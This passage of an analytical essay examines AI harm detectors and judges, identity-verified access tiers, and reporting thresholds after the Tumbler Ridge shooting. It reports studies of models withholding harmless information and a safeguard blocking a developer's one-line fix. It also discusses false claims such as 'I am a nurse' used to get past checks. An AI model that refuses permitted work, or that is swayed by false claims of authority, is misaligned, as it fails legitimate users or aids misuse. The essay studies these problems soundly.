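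Steering towards refusal can only produce a refusal, however good the condition that triggers it. A company could instead use a harm score to choose among several responses, such as a refusal, a crisis protocol, a closer check or an answer from a weaker model.

*HARC* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly. That could help with tool-using models that carry out requests despite a readable signal of harm. But a false signal of harm would then also lead more reliably to a refusal. Unless the training distinguishes a request for a suicide method from a person's account of wanting to die, the model could become more likely to turn that person away.

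## Can the missing facts be supplied, and do detectors use them?

If two people send a language model exactly the same input, its activations are the same, apart from small random differences in hardware rounding. So no probe can distinguish the two people, however good its training data, and neither can conditional steering.

Suppose 100 people each paste the same sentence into a chatbot, asking for a program that exploits a known flaw in an old mail server. Ninety-five are security testers working with the server owner's permission, and five are intruders. A context-blind detector gives all 100 requests the same score, so any fixed rule based on that score blocks all of them or none. The company must either obstruct 95 people doing their jobs or help five people break in. Tossing a coin for each request wouldn't help, because on average it would stop 47.5 testers and 2.5 intruders, the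 same 19-to-1 ratio.

A more capable model could at most use the wording to estimate the proportion of intruders to testers among the senders. If it estimated that about one sender in twenty is an intruder, the company could consider whether missing one intruder is worse than blocking 19 testers, but it still couldn't tell which senders were intruders.

People seldom send identical requests, and the gains from training on matched pairs showed that the clues distinguishing most requests are worth using. But the two requests in each pair asked for different things, and Schwarz labelled them by what the text asked for, not by the sender's hidden intent or real authorisation. If an intruder copies a tester's request, a detector that sees only the text cannot tell the two senders apart.

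### Where each fact could come from

The only way past this limit is to give the system more input. The table lists the factors that courts use, including those in the Rabat test, and where a company that runs a chatbot might find each one.

| Factor | In the prompt | In a longer history | In account data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes | Yes, including code words that the user explained earlier | No |
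| Stated purpose | If the user gives one | Yes, and whether it has changed | If the user described their work when applying for access |
| Actual intent | Hints only | More hints | Few hints, such as an earlier ban |
| Speaker's authority | Only as a claim | Only as a claim | Identity and employer, if the company has checked them |
| Audience | If the user says who will read the result | Sometimes | Nowhere, unless the company also runs the platform where it will appear |
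| Reach | If the user mentions a plan to publish | Sometimes | Nowhere, with the same exception |
| Likelihood of harm | Hints, such as a named target | Hints, such as steps already taken | Almost nowhere |
| Imminence | If the user gives a date | Yes, if a plan develops over several days | Nowhere |

Only the content is reliably in the prompt. Actual intent isn't directly in any of the three places, so a detector has to infer it from hints. A jury also infers intent, but it can hear witnesses. Records can partly establish authority. For example, an employer's name can show that someone tests security for a living without showing that the owner of this mail server agreed to a test. Reach and likelihood often depend on what people do after the chatbot answers.

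A longer history helps most with purpose and imminence, because plans develop and stories change. It would also reveal a pattern of messages like Counterman's. But a company can only use a history that it keeps, and some business customers choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the replies. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the safety systems that work with this service evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks may show only across several. OpenAI is previewing a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting its staff see the content.

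### Glossaries and changed policies

Supplying a fact helps only if the detector uses it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 language models that judged whether prompts were safe. Three were specialized for safety and the rest were general-purpose.

One test used 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. A judge that had not seen a new term before would often have to guess whether the prompt was safe. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the judge flags, and a perfect judge scores 1.) With explanations, smaller models such as Llama 70B did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding explanations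 from other prompts did not notably reduce performance, which suggests that the judges could distinguish relevant from irrelevant information.

The researchers also tried 779 prompts and replies in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Explaining regional terms did not consistently help there, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

The judges did much worse when Alloula and colleagues gave them altered policies. A service might, for example, allow a normally forbidden subject, or treat questions about wine as unsafe in a country where alcohol is taboo. Under the altered policies, the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training.

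Alloula and colleagues explain both results by how strongly a judge leans towards an answer before it reads the new information:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

If an explanation is four times as likely to accompany a harmless request as a harmful one, a judge that starts at even odds should move to 80% harmless. A judge that starts at 99 to 1 odds that the request is harmful should move only to about 25 to 1, which still rates it 96% likely to be harmful. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the models compute anything like this. But the pattern fits the finding that judges learned new words but did not readily adopt new rules.

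Other evidence is mixed. Alloula and colleagues mention an earlier study of four AI judges, some of which adapted when the definition of safety became more lenient. They also mention a study in which safety judges such as Llama Guard missed a very large share of unsafe cases when the right answer depended on a user's profile. Gligorić and colleagues found that a longer prompt helped GPT-4 with counterspeech. That instruction probably worked because it didn't strongly conflict with GPT-4's existing tendencies, since few people think that condemning a slogan is the same as chanting it.

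A tester's authorisation is more like a changed rule than a new word, because the detector can already recognise a request for a working exploit, and the authorisation changes how it should respond. If this comparison holds, the study's discouraging results are more relevant to security work than its encouraging ones.

### The same advice, different people

Sometimes the person at risk is the one asking. Advice to pay off a loan early is sensible for someone with savings but dangerous for someone who needs the money for insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients at low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.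 OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once with a client's profile and once without.

Without a client profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For moderately vulnerable clients, health advice scored about a point lower than it had without a profile, while financial advice scored roughly the same. For clients with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the context-blind scores were slightly too low for them.

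The researchers didn't check o3's scores against those of human experts, and o3 may mark an answer down because it has read that someone is poor and ill, regardless of what the answer says. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because it held for all three models and both subjects.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could supply the missing profile themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question before the model answered, using either the facts that professionals said mattered most for safety or those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the safety scores given with and without the profile. Even if a user had known exactly what to disclose, a judge without the profile would still have rated the advice safer than a judge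 with it.

These scores changed a lot with context, but the judgments of the models that Alloula and colleagues tested as judges hardly changed when the policy did. One possible reason is that models learn in training to take more care with vulnerable people, so a profile of a sick, indebted person fits their training, whereas a policy that permits a forbidden subject contradicts it.

### When the user explains

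People who get an unhelpful answer often try again and explain why they asked. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, CarryOnBench. They paired 398 requests that look harmful with innocent purposes adapted from CASE-Bench (2025), a collection of contexts that human annotators had checked. In one conversation, a user asks how to run an Instagram page that mimics a celebrity, then explains that it's for a marketing class.

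A language model played the user in conversations of 4 to 12 turns, following a script that set the type of each message. In some conversations the user explained the purpose of the request at least once. In others the user only complained, reworded the request or gave filler replies such as "I see, okay." For each request the researchers listed about 18 harmless pieces of information the user needed and counted how many the tested model supplied. Another model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

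The table shows results for six of the 14 models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of the list that each model supplied, and the last two give the average harm score. For whole conversations, that score comes from the most harmful reply.

| Model | First reply, no purpose given | Single reply, purpose given at once | Conversation with explanation | Conversation without | Harm, first reply | Harm, with explanation |
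|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Stating the purpose at the outset roughly doubled what most of these models supplied, so they had been withholding information they had. Thirteen of the 14 supplied even more over a conversation in which the user explained later. That comparison slightly favors conversations, because a model that replies several times has more chances to cover the list. A fairer comparison is between conversations with and without an explanation, where the explanation added 17 to 37 percentage points and complaining added much less.

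As the models became more helpful, their responses also became more harmful, by amounts that varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much more help with a small rise in harm, while Qwen3-Next 80B came close to the harmful range. But Qwen3-Next's harm score also rose to 3.3 in conversations where nobody explained anything, so much of its increase came from talking for longer. Models that firmly refused at first ended up about as harmful as the rest.

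This is the most encouraging evidence that language models use context, but it concerns the models' own answers. A separate detector that blocks the first message would end the conversation before the user could explain. To benefit from clarification, a company has to let the model ask or the user reply before the detector's decision is final.

### Anyone can type "I am a nurse"

CarryOnBench gives every user a harmless purpose before the conversation starts, so all of its users are honest. Real users can lie, and if saying "I am a nurse" is enough to get an answer about fatal doses, a poisoner can say it too.

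Economists call such statements cheap talk, and their value depends on who makes them. Of the 100 people asking about the mail server, perhaps 57 of the 95 testers and one of the five intruders add "I have the owner's permission." Only 1.7% of those 58 are intruders, compared with 5% of the whole group, so the claim is good evidence that someone is a tester. Then somebody posts online that the phrase works, and all five intruders add it. Now 5 of the 62 people making the claim are intruders, or 8%, and the 38 who don't make it are all testers. The claim is now weak evidence that someone is an intruder, but a detector trained on conversations from before the post would still treat it as reassuring.

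Such claims still have some value. Many people who might misuse an answer are impulsive or haven't read the post, and a lie can conflict with the rest of the conversation. For example, someone who claims to be a nurse but asks which drug a coroner would miss is no longer credible. For many requests, a liar could also do so little harm that believing everyone is the better policy.

The law gives some support to believing people, since the chemistry lecturer who believes a stranger and answers his question isn't guilty if the stranger lied about his plans. This may reassure a company less than it reassures her, because the company answers the same question for thousands of strangers and can be practically certain that some are lying, even though it doesn't know which.

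A user's claim to intend harm deserves more belief than a claim to have a harmless purpose. Apart from people who are joking, writing fiction or testing the system, hardly anyone gains by telling a chatbot that they plan to poison a colleague. A statement is therefore stronger evidence when it hurts the user's case than when it helps, and a detector could reasonably give it more weight.

### Checking the claim

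A company can also find out who someone is and apply a different rule to their account. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users get Mythos, whose safeguards permit more security and biology work. The current version, 5.2, works the same way.

This gets past the identical-input limit because the account is an additional input. It also avoids the problem of judges that ignore context, because ordinary software, not a language model, handles the context. If a probe gives a tester and an intruder the same score, the software can look up each account and apply a higher threshold to the tester.

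Anthropic has three levels of access for security work, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026.

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
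| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both individuals and organisations describe the work they do. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A penetration-testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic wants sources it can check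 independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any activity the user describes as malicious. Approved users may still be blocked from work that their level permits.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works in much the same way. As OpenAI describes it for GPT-5.5, most users get the standard safeguards, approved defenders get more precise ones, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for people who carry out authorised attacks. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended work and risk, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals go through a government ID check. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or go back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI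 requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Access for biologists is narrower. Anthropic told researchers in *Expanding support for scientists* that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions because of their dual-use risks. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic then set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, through which life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI limits its equivalent to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety controls as well as the intended research. It admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

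### Identity is not permission

These checks establish who the applicant is much better than what the applicant will do. Anthropic asks an in-house red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That is a promise about all future tests, and it doesn't show whether the owner of the server in today's request has agreed. OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use work that has a malicious purpose or exceeds the user's authorisation, and these two conditions closely match the I and C in Schwarz's formula. But OpenAI reviews the user before they have asked for anything.

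Credentials don't establish a user's purpose either. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biology research the company found concerning. Checking whether these users were scientists would not have screened them out.

Thieves can also take over an approved account, and the extra access makes such an account worth stealing. Schwarz cites older intrusion-detection research in which a monitor could miss an attacker using valid credentials. This risk is presumably why both companies combine identity checks with strict login rules.

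Even so, verification can do far better than any detector that reads only the request and so has to treat everybody alike. Suppose 80 of the 95 testers pass the checks and one of the five intruders has stolen a verified account. If the company answers only verified accounts, it helps 80 testers and one intruder, and blocks 15 testers and four intruders.

### Who is left out, and what the rest give up

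The 15 testers who stay blocked are probably not a random sample. A security tester who works alone, however skilled, can get only the lowest of Anthropic's levels, and a new firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Testers who work for clients need a second approval, because the basic one covers only their own organisation's systems. OpenAI does not allow use for outside customers.

Where an applicant works, and for whom, can matter too. In an earlier October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but they can count against an honest tester because of its country or clients, and the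 tester can do little about its country's laws.

An access programme is also a kind of detector, and it produces false positives too. Before it introduced the three levels, Anthropic wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Applicants also bear a heavier burden of proof than British terrorism law puts on a journalist claiming a reasonable excuse, because they have to prove their whole case to the company's satisfaction before starting work.

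Members give up privacy in exchange for access. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data by default so that it can monitor for misuse, and it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. Its identity checks run through an outside firm, Persona, and may involve storing a template of the user's face, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. A security firm's retained conversations could describe unpatched holes in a client's network, which the client would be especially reluctant to have stored on another company's computers.

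Anthropic is trying to reduce this drawback. Some organisations that already have a data-retention exemption can keep it, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer will do any human review instead of Anthropic. This protects confidential work better, but a dishonest organisation would be reviewing itself, and only the automated checks could catch it.

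Selective access also gives the companies a new kind of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic approves in two weeks has an advantage over a rival still waiting, even if the two are equally trustworthy.

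Some people would rather not apply at all. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes asking Claude to look for security gaps in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of any exemption from data retention, and instead used an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

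This is one angry account. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't need special access, but a one-line repair to one's own product sounds like everyday development, so the safeguards seem to have misfired. The developer adds that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open models with the safeguards removed. That is a strong argument against blocking anything those models already do well. It is weaker for the most advanced capabilities, because an intruder without a verified account has to use a less capable model.

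## When is a flagged conversation dangerous enough to report to the police?

When a detector flags a conversation, the company can refuse to answer, close the account or call the police. Calling the police needs the most confidence, because the company can't undo a police visit the way it can restore an account. The call is also the only option that warns anyone outside the company.

### What happened to the Tumbler Ridge account

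On 10 February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an education assistant and five children at her former school, and finally herself. Sixteen days later O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about the company's earlier dealings with her. The letter gives this sequence:

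1. OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account.
2. People reviewed the account to decide whether it had broken the company's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police.
3. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for breaking the policy.
4. It did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI employees disagreed about the fourth step. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided that the posts did not meet the company's standard, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". According to The Next Web's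 *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the employees who wanted to report her had seen signs of an imminent risk, so the two groups applied much the same test to the same posts and reached different conclusions.

The decisive error was therefore in the threshold that people applied after detection. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. That may be worth doing, but neither a lower automated threshold nor a more accurate activation probe would have made a difference in June 2025, because the automated systems had already flagged the account.

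OpenAI has more or less accepted that not referring the account to the police was an error. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. That judgement is easier to make now that eight people are dead, and nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, because the police would still have had to find grounds to act. Outsiders also can't judge how clear the warning was, because the conversations are not public. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

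Detection did fail in one respect. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases.

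Dropping the requirement for those details makes sense, because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. Suppose a teenager writes every night about shooting his classmates and asks how quickly the police reached earlier school attacks, but never names a day or a weapon. A reviewer looking for a target, means and timing would find only a target. Under the new criteria, the reviewer could consider the whole pattern.

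But the change is smaller than it may sound, because O'Leary still described the aim as catching a potential risk of "imminent violence". Reviewers now have to judge whether violence is close even if they haven't been told when it will happen.

The letter doesn't give the date the looser criteria took effect. If they took effect before the attack, nobody had used them to reconsider the account that OpenAI closed in June. In March, Solomon asked the company to reassess whether to refer every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

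### Imminence in punishment and in warning

*Brandenburg* made imminence a condition for punishing incitement. If a speaker calls for a riot next year, other people have time to argue back and the police have time to prepare, so the state doesn't need to punish the words. But the same delay is a reason to report a planned attack. The police have time to investigate if the attack is eight months away, whereas a report made ten minutes before it may arrive too late. A company that only warns people about imminent attacks will miss many of the cases where a warning could do the most good.

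Imminence is still useful as evidence. Most violent talk doesn't lead to violence, and a person who has chosen a day is probably more serious than one who hasn't. An immediate danger also leaves no time for gentler measures, such as persuading someone to see a doctor. But neither point justifies ignoring a detailed plan because it has no date.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A psychiatrist, hired by a defence lawyer to examine a man accused of a violent sexual assault, learned that the man planned to kidnap, rape and kill women in Vancouver. The judges allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this despite lawyer-client confidentiality. They asked whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, but by "imminent" they meant urgent. They said a prisoner's vow to kill somebody on his release in three years could meet the test, but a remark made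 in a flash of anger usually would not.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known American case on warnings also began with a threat to be carried out weeks later. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October.

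In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients may attack. This duty applies when a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession. The therapist may have to warn the intended victim, tell the police or take other steps.

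Poddar's case has obvious parallels with OpenAI's, including a superior who stopped a junior colleague from taking matters further. But a therapist has much better evidence than a company does. Poddar's psychologist had met him repeatedly, could ask what he meant and could watch him as he answered. A company mostly has text, sometimes from a person whose real name it doesn't know. A therapist also has colleagues and professional practice to measure a decision against, whereas reviewers of chatbot conversations have no comparable standard for what they should have concluded.

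A therapist may see a few dozen patients, while O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. If a duty to protect applied to all those users, OpenAI would be under pressure to monitor everyone.

California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A similar rule might not have covered Van Rootselaar if she never mentioned her school or her family, and the public doesn't know whether she did.

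Justice William Clark argued in dissent that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that the ruling could therefore lead to more violence. His objection also applies to chatbots, since a person who expects a police visit may stop describing violent thoughts to a system that could have directed them to help.

### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

American judges may now have to decide whether an AI company owes anyone a similar duty. The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head and neck, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, alleging that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the legal action to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed the new suits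 to OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On 21 September, British Columbia itself sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. It wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety staff.

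When Altman apologised in April, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found. In June the federal government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

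| Standard | What the company or therapist must find | Must the danger be imminent? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | A credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A credible risk, even if the user hasn't discussed target, means and timing | Yes | No |
| *Tarasoff* | A serious danger of violence to another person | No | Yes, for therapists in California |
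| Bill C-34, as introduced | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | The text doesn't require it | No, because it provides for guidelines |

A suspected risk is a low threshold, and many writers of violent fiction could meet it. The Commission could set a higher one, since it would decide when companies "should" notify the police, and under the bill it would have to consider free expression and privacy.

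The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had asked for. The bill also doesn't create a general right to sue over online harms, as the lawyer Sookman (2026) notes, so victims would still have to rely on existing law.

On 19 November, experts were still urging MPs to pass the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Even if they do, there will be a "long runway" before the law takes effect, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026), because the government must first appoint the Commission and consult on its regulations. Until then, each company can decide when to report a threat of violence to the Canadian police. Solomon has demanded details of the safety protocols of AI platforms operating in Canada, according to The Logic.

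### Who else a lower threshold would catch

The public knows only that the flagged posts described scenarios of gun violence over several days. A crime novelist might write posts that fit this description, and so might some people with intrusive thoughts, who are horrified by the violence they imagine and want it to stop. A lower threshold for reporting will send the police to some of these people, and to users whom the detector or the reviewers misread.

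The base-rate problem remains when people review the flags. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and five belong to people who are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 50 accounts to the police and catch one attacker, while under a looser rule they refer 1,000 and catch four. With the looser rule, they find three more attackers but also report 947 more people who had planned nothing. These numbers are invented, but any company that loosens its criteria faces this kind of trade-off. Whether loosening them is worthwhile depends a lot on what the police do next. Discreet records checks would be a small harm compared with the benefit of preventing three attacks, but 947 visits by armed officers would be a serious harm, and dangerous for people already in crisis.

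The best argument for reporting more conversations is that the police can learn things that no detector can read from the text. They may know whether the person owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has been visited by officers before. A company that insists on strong evidence before it refers anyone is waiting for facts that the police are better placed to find. But reporting more works only if officers treat a referral as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a threat. The police arrested Paul Chambers over his airport joke even though the airport had already graded it "non-credible".

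Reporting duties also raise privacy concerns. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned that holding companies liable for reporting what users privately type creates its own risks. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and large penalties would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The bill as introduced does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and it leaves notification to guidelines. But even without a statute, a company facing 37 claims over one report it didn't make has reason to become more cautious.

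Companies can also intervene without reporting a user to the police. Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. That could help reach people who are frightened of their own thoughts without involving the police. But the interruption must be immediate, while suicide-prevention guidance advises staying engaged, so a clumsy interruption could feel like another refusal.

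### What it would take to judge the new rule

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account shows that the new criteria catch the case that prompted public scrutiny of them. It doesn't show how many other people they catch. To work that out, researchers would need at least four kinds of data:

- how many accounts the detector flags, how many of those people review, and how many they refer under the old and new criteria
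- what the police found after each referral, such as a weapon, a written plan or nothing
- what later happened to users whom reviewers considered but did not refer
- what happened to people reported by mistake, including searches, detentions and injuries

The third is the hardest to collect, because a company usually learns about a missed attacker from the news. Successes are also hard to count. If officers take away someone's guns and no attack follows, nobody can be sure one would have happened otherwise, and the case may look like a false alarm. Attacks are also so rare that a year without one would be weak evidence that the rule works. Researchers would do better to count weapons and concrete plans, which are more common and can be recorded by the police at the time.

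The review that Solomon asked for could supply part of the first item. If OpenAI applied the old and new criteria to a year of flagged messages, it would learn how many more people it would refer to the police under the new criteria, but not how many of those people were dangerous.

Bill C-34 would be of limited help because it would not require companies to report the outcomes of their referrals. They would have to give the Commission their referral criteria, "if any", the number of notifications, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances, and so would any data that companies gave to accredited researchers. There are good reasons to keep the details of a police investigation secret, but totals for what the police found need not identify anyone, and the government could add them to the reporting requirements by regulation.

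## Who should bear the cost of a detector's mistakes?

A company could know exactly how often its detector is wrong and still have to decide which errors it would rather make. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Suppose a detector puts the probability that a request is harmful at p. Blocking does damage only if the request was harmless, and answering does damage only if it was harmful. If a wrongful block costs c_b and a miss costs c_m, the average damage is (1 − p) × c_b from blocking and p × c_m from answering. Blocking does less damage when

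p > c_b / (c_b + c_m)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, a detector should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 999 times worse than a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. A company that weighed the errors this way would be right to block a group of requests even if 99.8% of them were harmless.

Criminal courts weigh the errors the other way round. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would require 99%. Judges don't usually put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but it means something near certainty.

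The rule needs a real probability, so a probe's raw score must be calibrated first. The harm from each kind of mistake also depends on the alternatives. A miss does only the extra harm that the answer makes possible, which is close to nothing if the user could have found the same help with a search engine. A wrongful block does less harm if the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Suppose a miss does 990 units of harm, refusing a legitimate user does 10, and giving that user a weaker answer does 1. The threshold is then 1% for refusing but only about 0.1% for switching models, so a company that can switch models has good reason to do so more often than it would refuse.

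The rule leaves out who bears the burden of mistakes. If a company blocks 999 chemists to stop one poisoner, the chemists bear it to protect people who may never have used the chatbot. That can be the right decision and still be unfair to the chemists, especially if they are blocked every working day.

### Why speech law accepts more misses

American courts protect lawful speech partly by deciding who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the 1950s California began requiring veterans claiming a property-tax exemption to sign an oath that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser refused and lost his exemption. The state's courts had read the rule to cover only advocacy the state could lawfully punish, so in theory it did not penalize lawful speech.

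In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for Speiser because California had made veterans prove their innocence. When a case is doubtful, the side with the burden of proof loses. Justice William Brennan added that people who know they may have to persuade an official will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law requires.

Lawyers call this self-censorship a chilling effect, and a detector's false-positive rate doesn't measure it. Suppose 1,000 biologists each send ten requests a day and a detector wrongly blocks half of them. If 900 of the biologists stop sending requests, the company's count of wrongful blocks falls from 5,000 a day to 500, even though the detector is no more accurate.

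The overbreadth doctrine addresses the same fear. Normally people can challenge a law only for what it does to them. In speech cases, someone whose own speech the state could punish may still ask a court to strike down a law because it covers a lot of protected speech relative to the speech it may lawfully punish. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty. Congress had in mind videos of people crushing small animals, but the wording also covered hunting videos. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court would not rely on that promise. A detector that raises 500 false alarms for every ten real ones would do badly on a test like this. Judges use the doctrine sparingly, though, and look for a narrower reading of the law first, as they did in *Hansen*.

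Brennan also wrote the opinion in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a system much closer to a harm detector. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without asking, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The justices unanimously reversed the conviction and set conditions for any such system:

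- The censor has to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Until the court decides, the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period.
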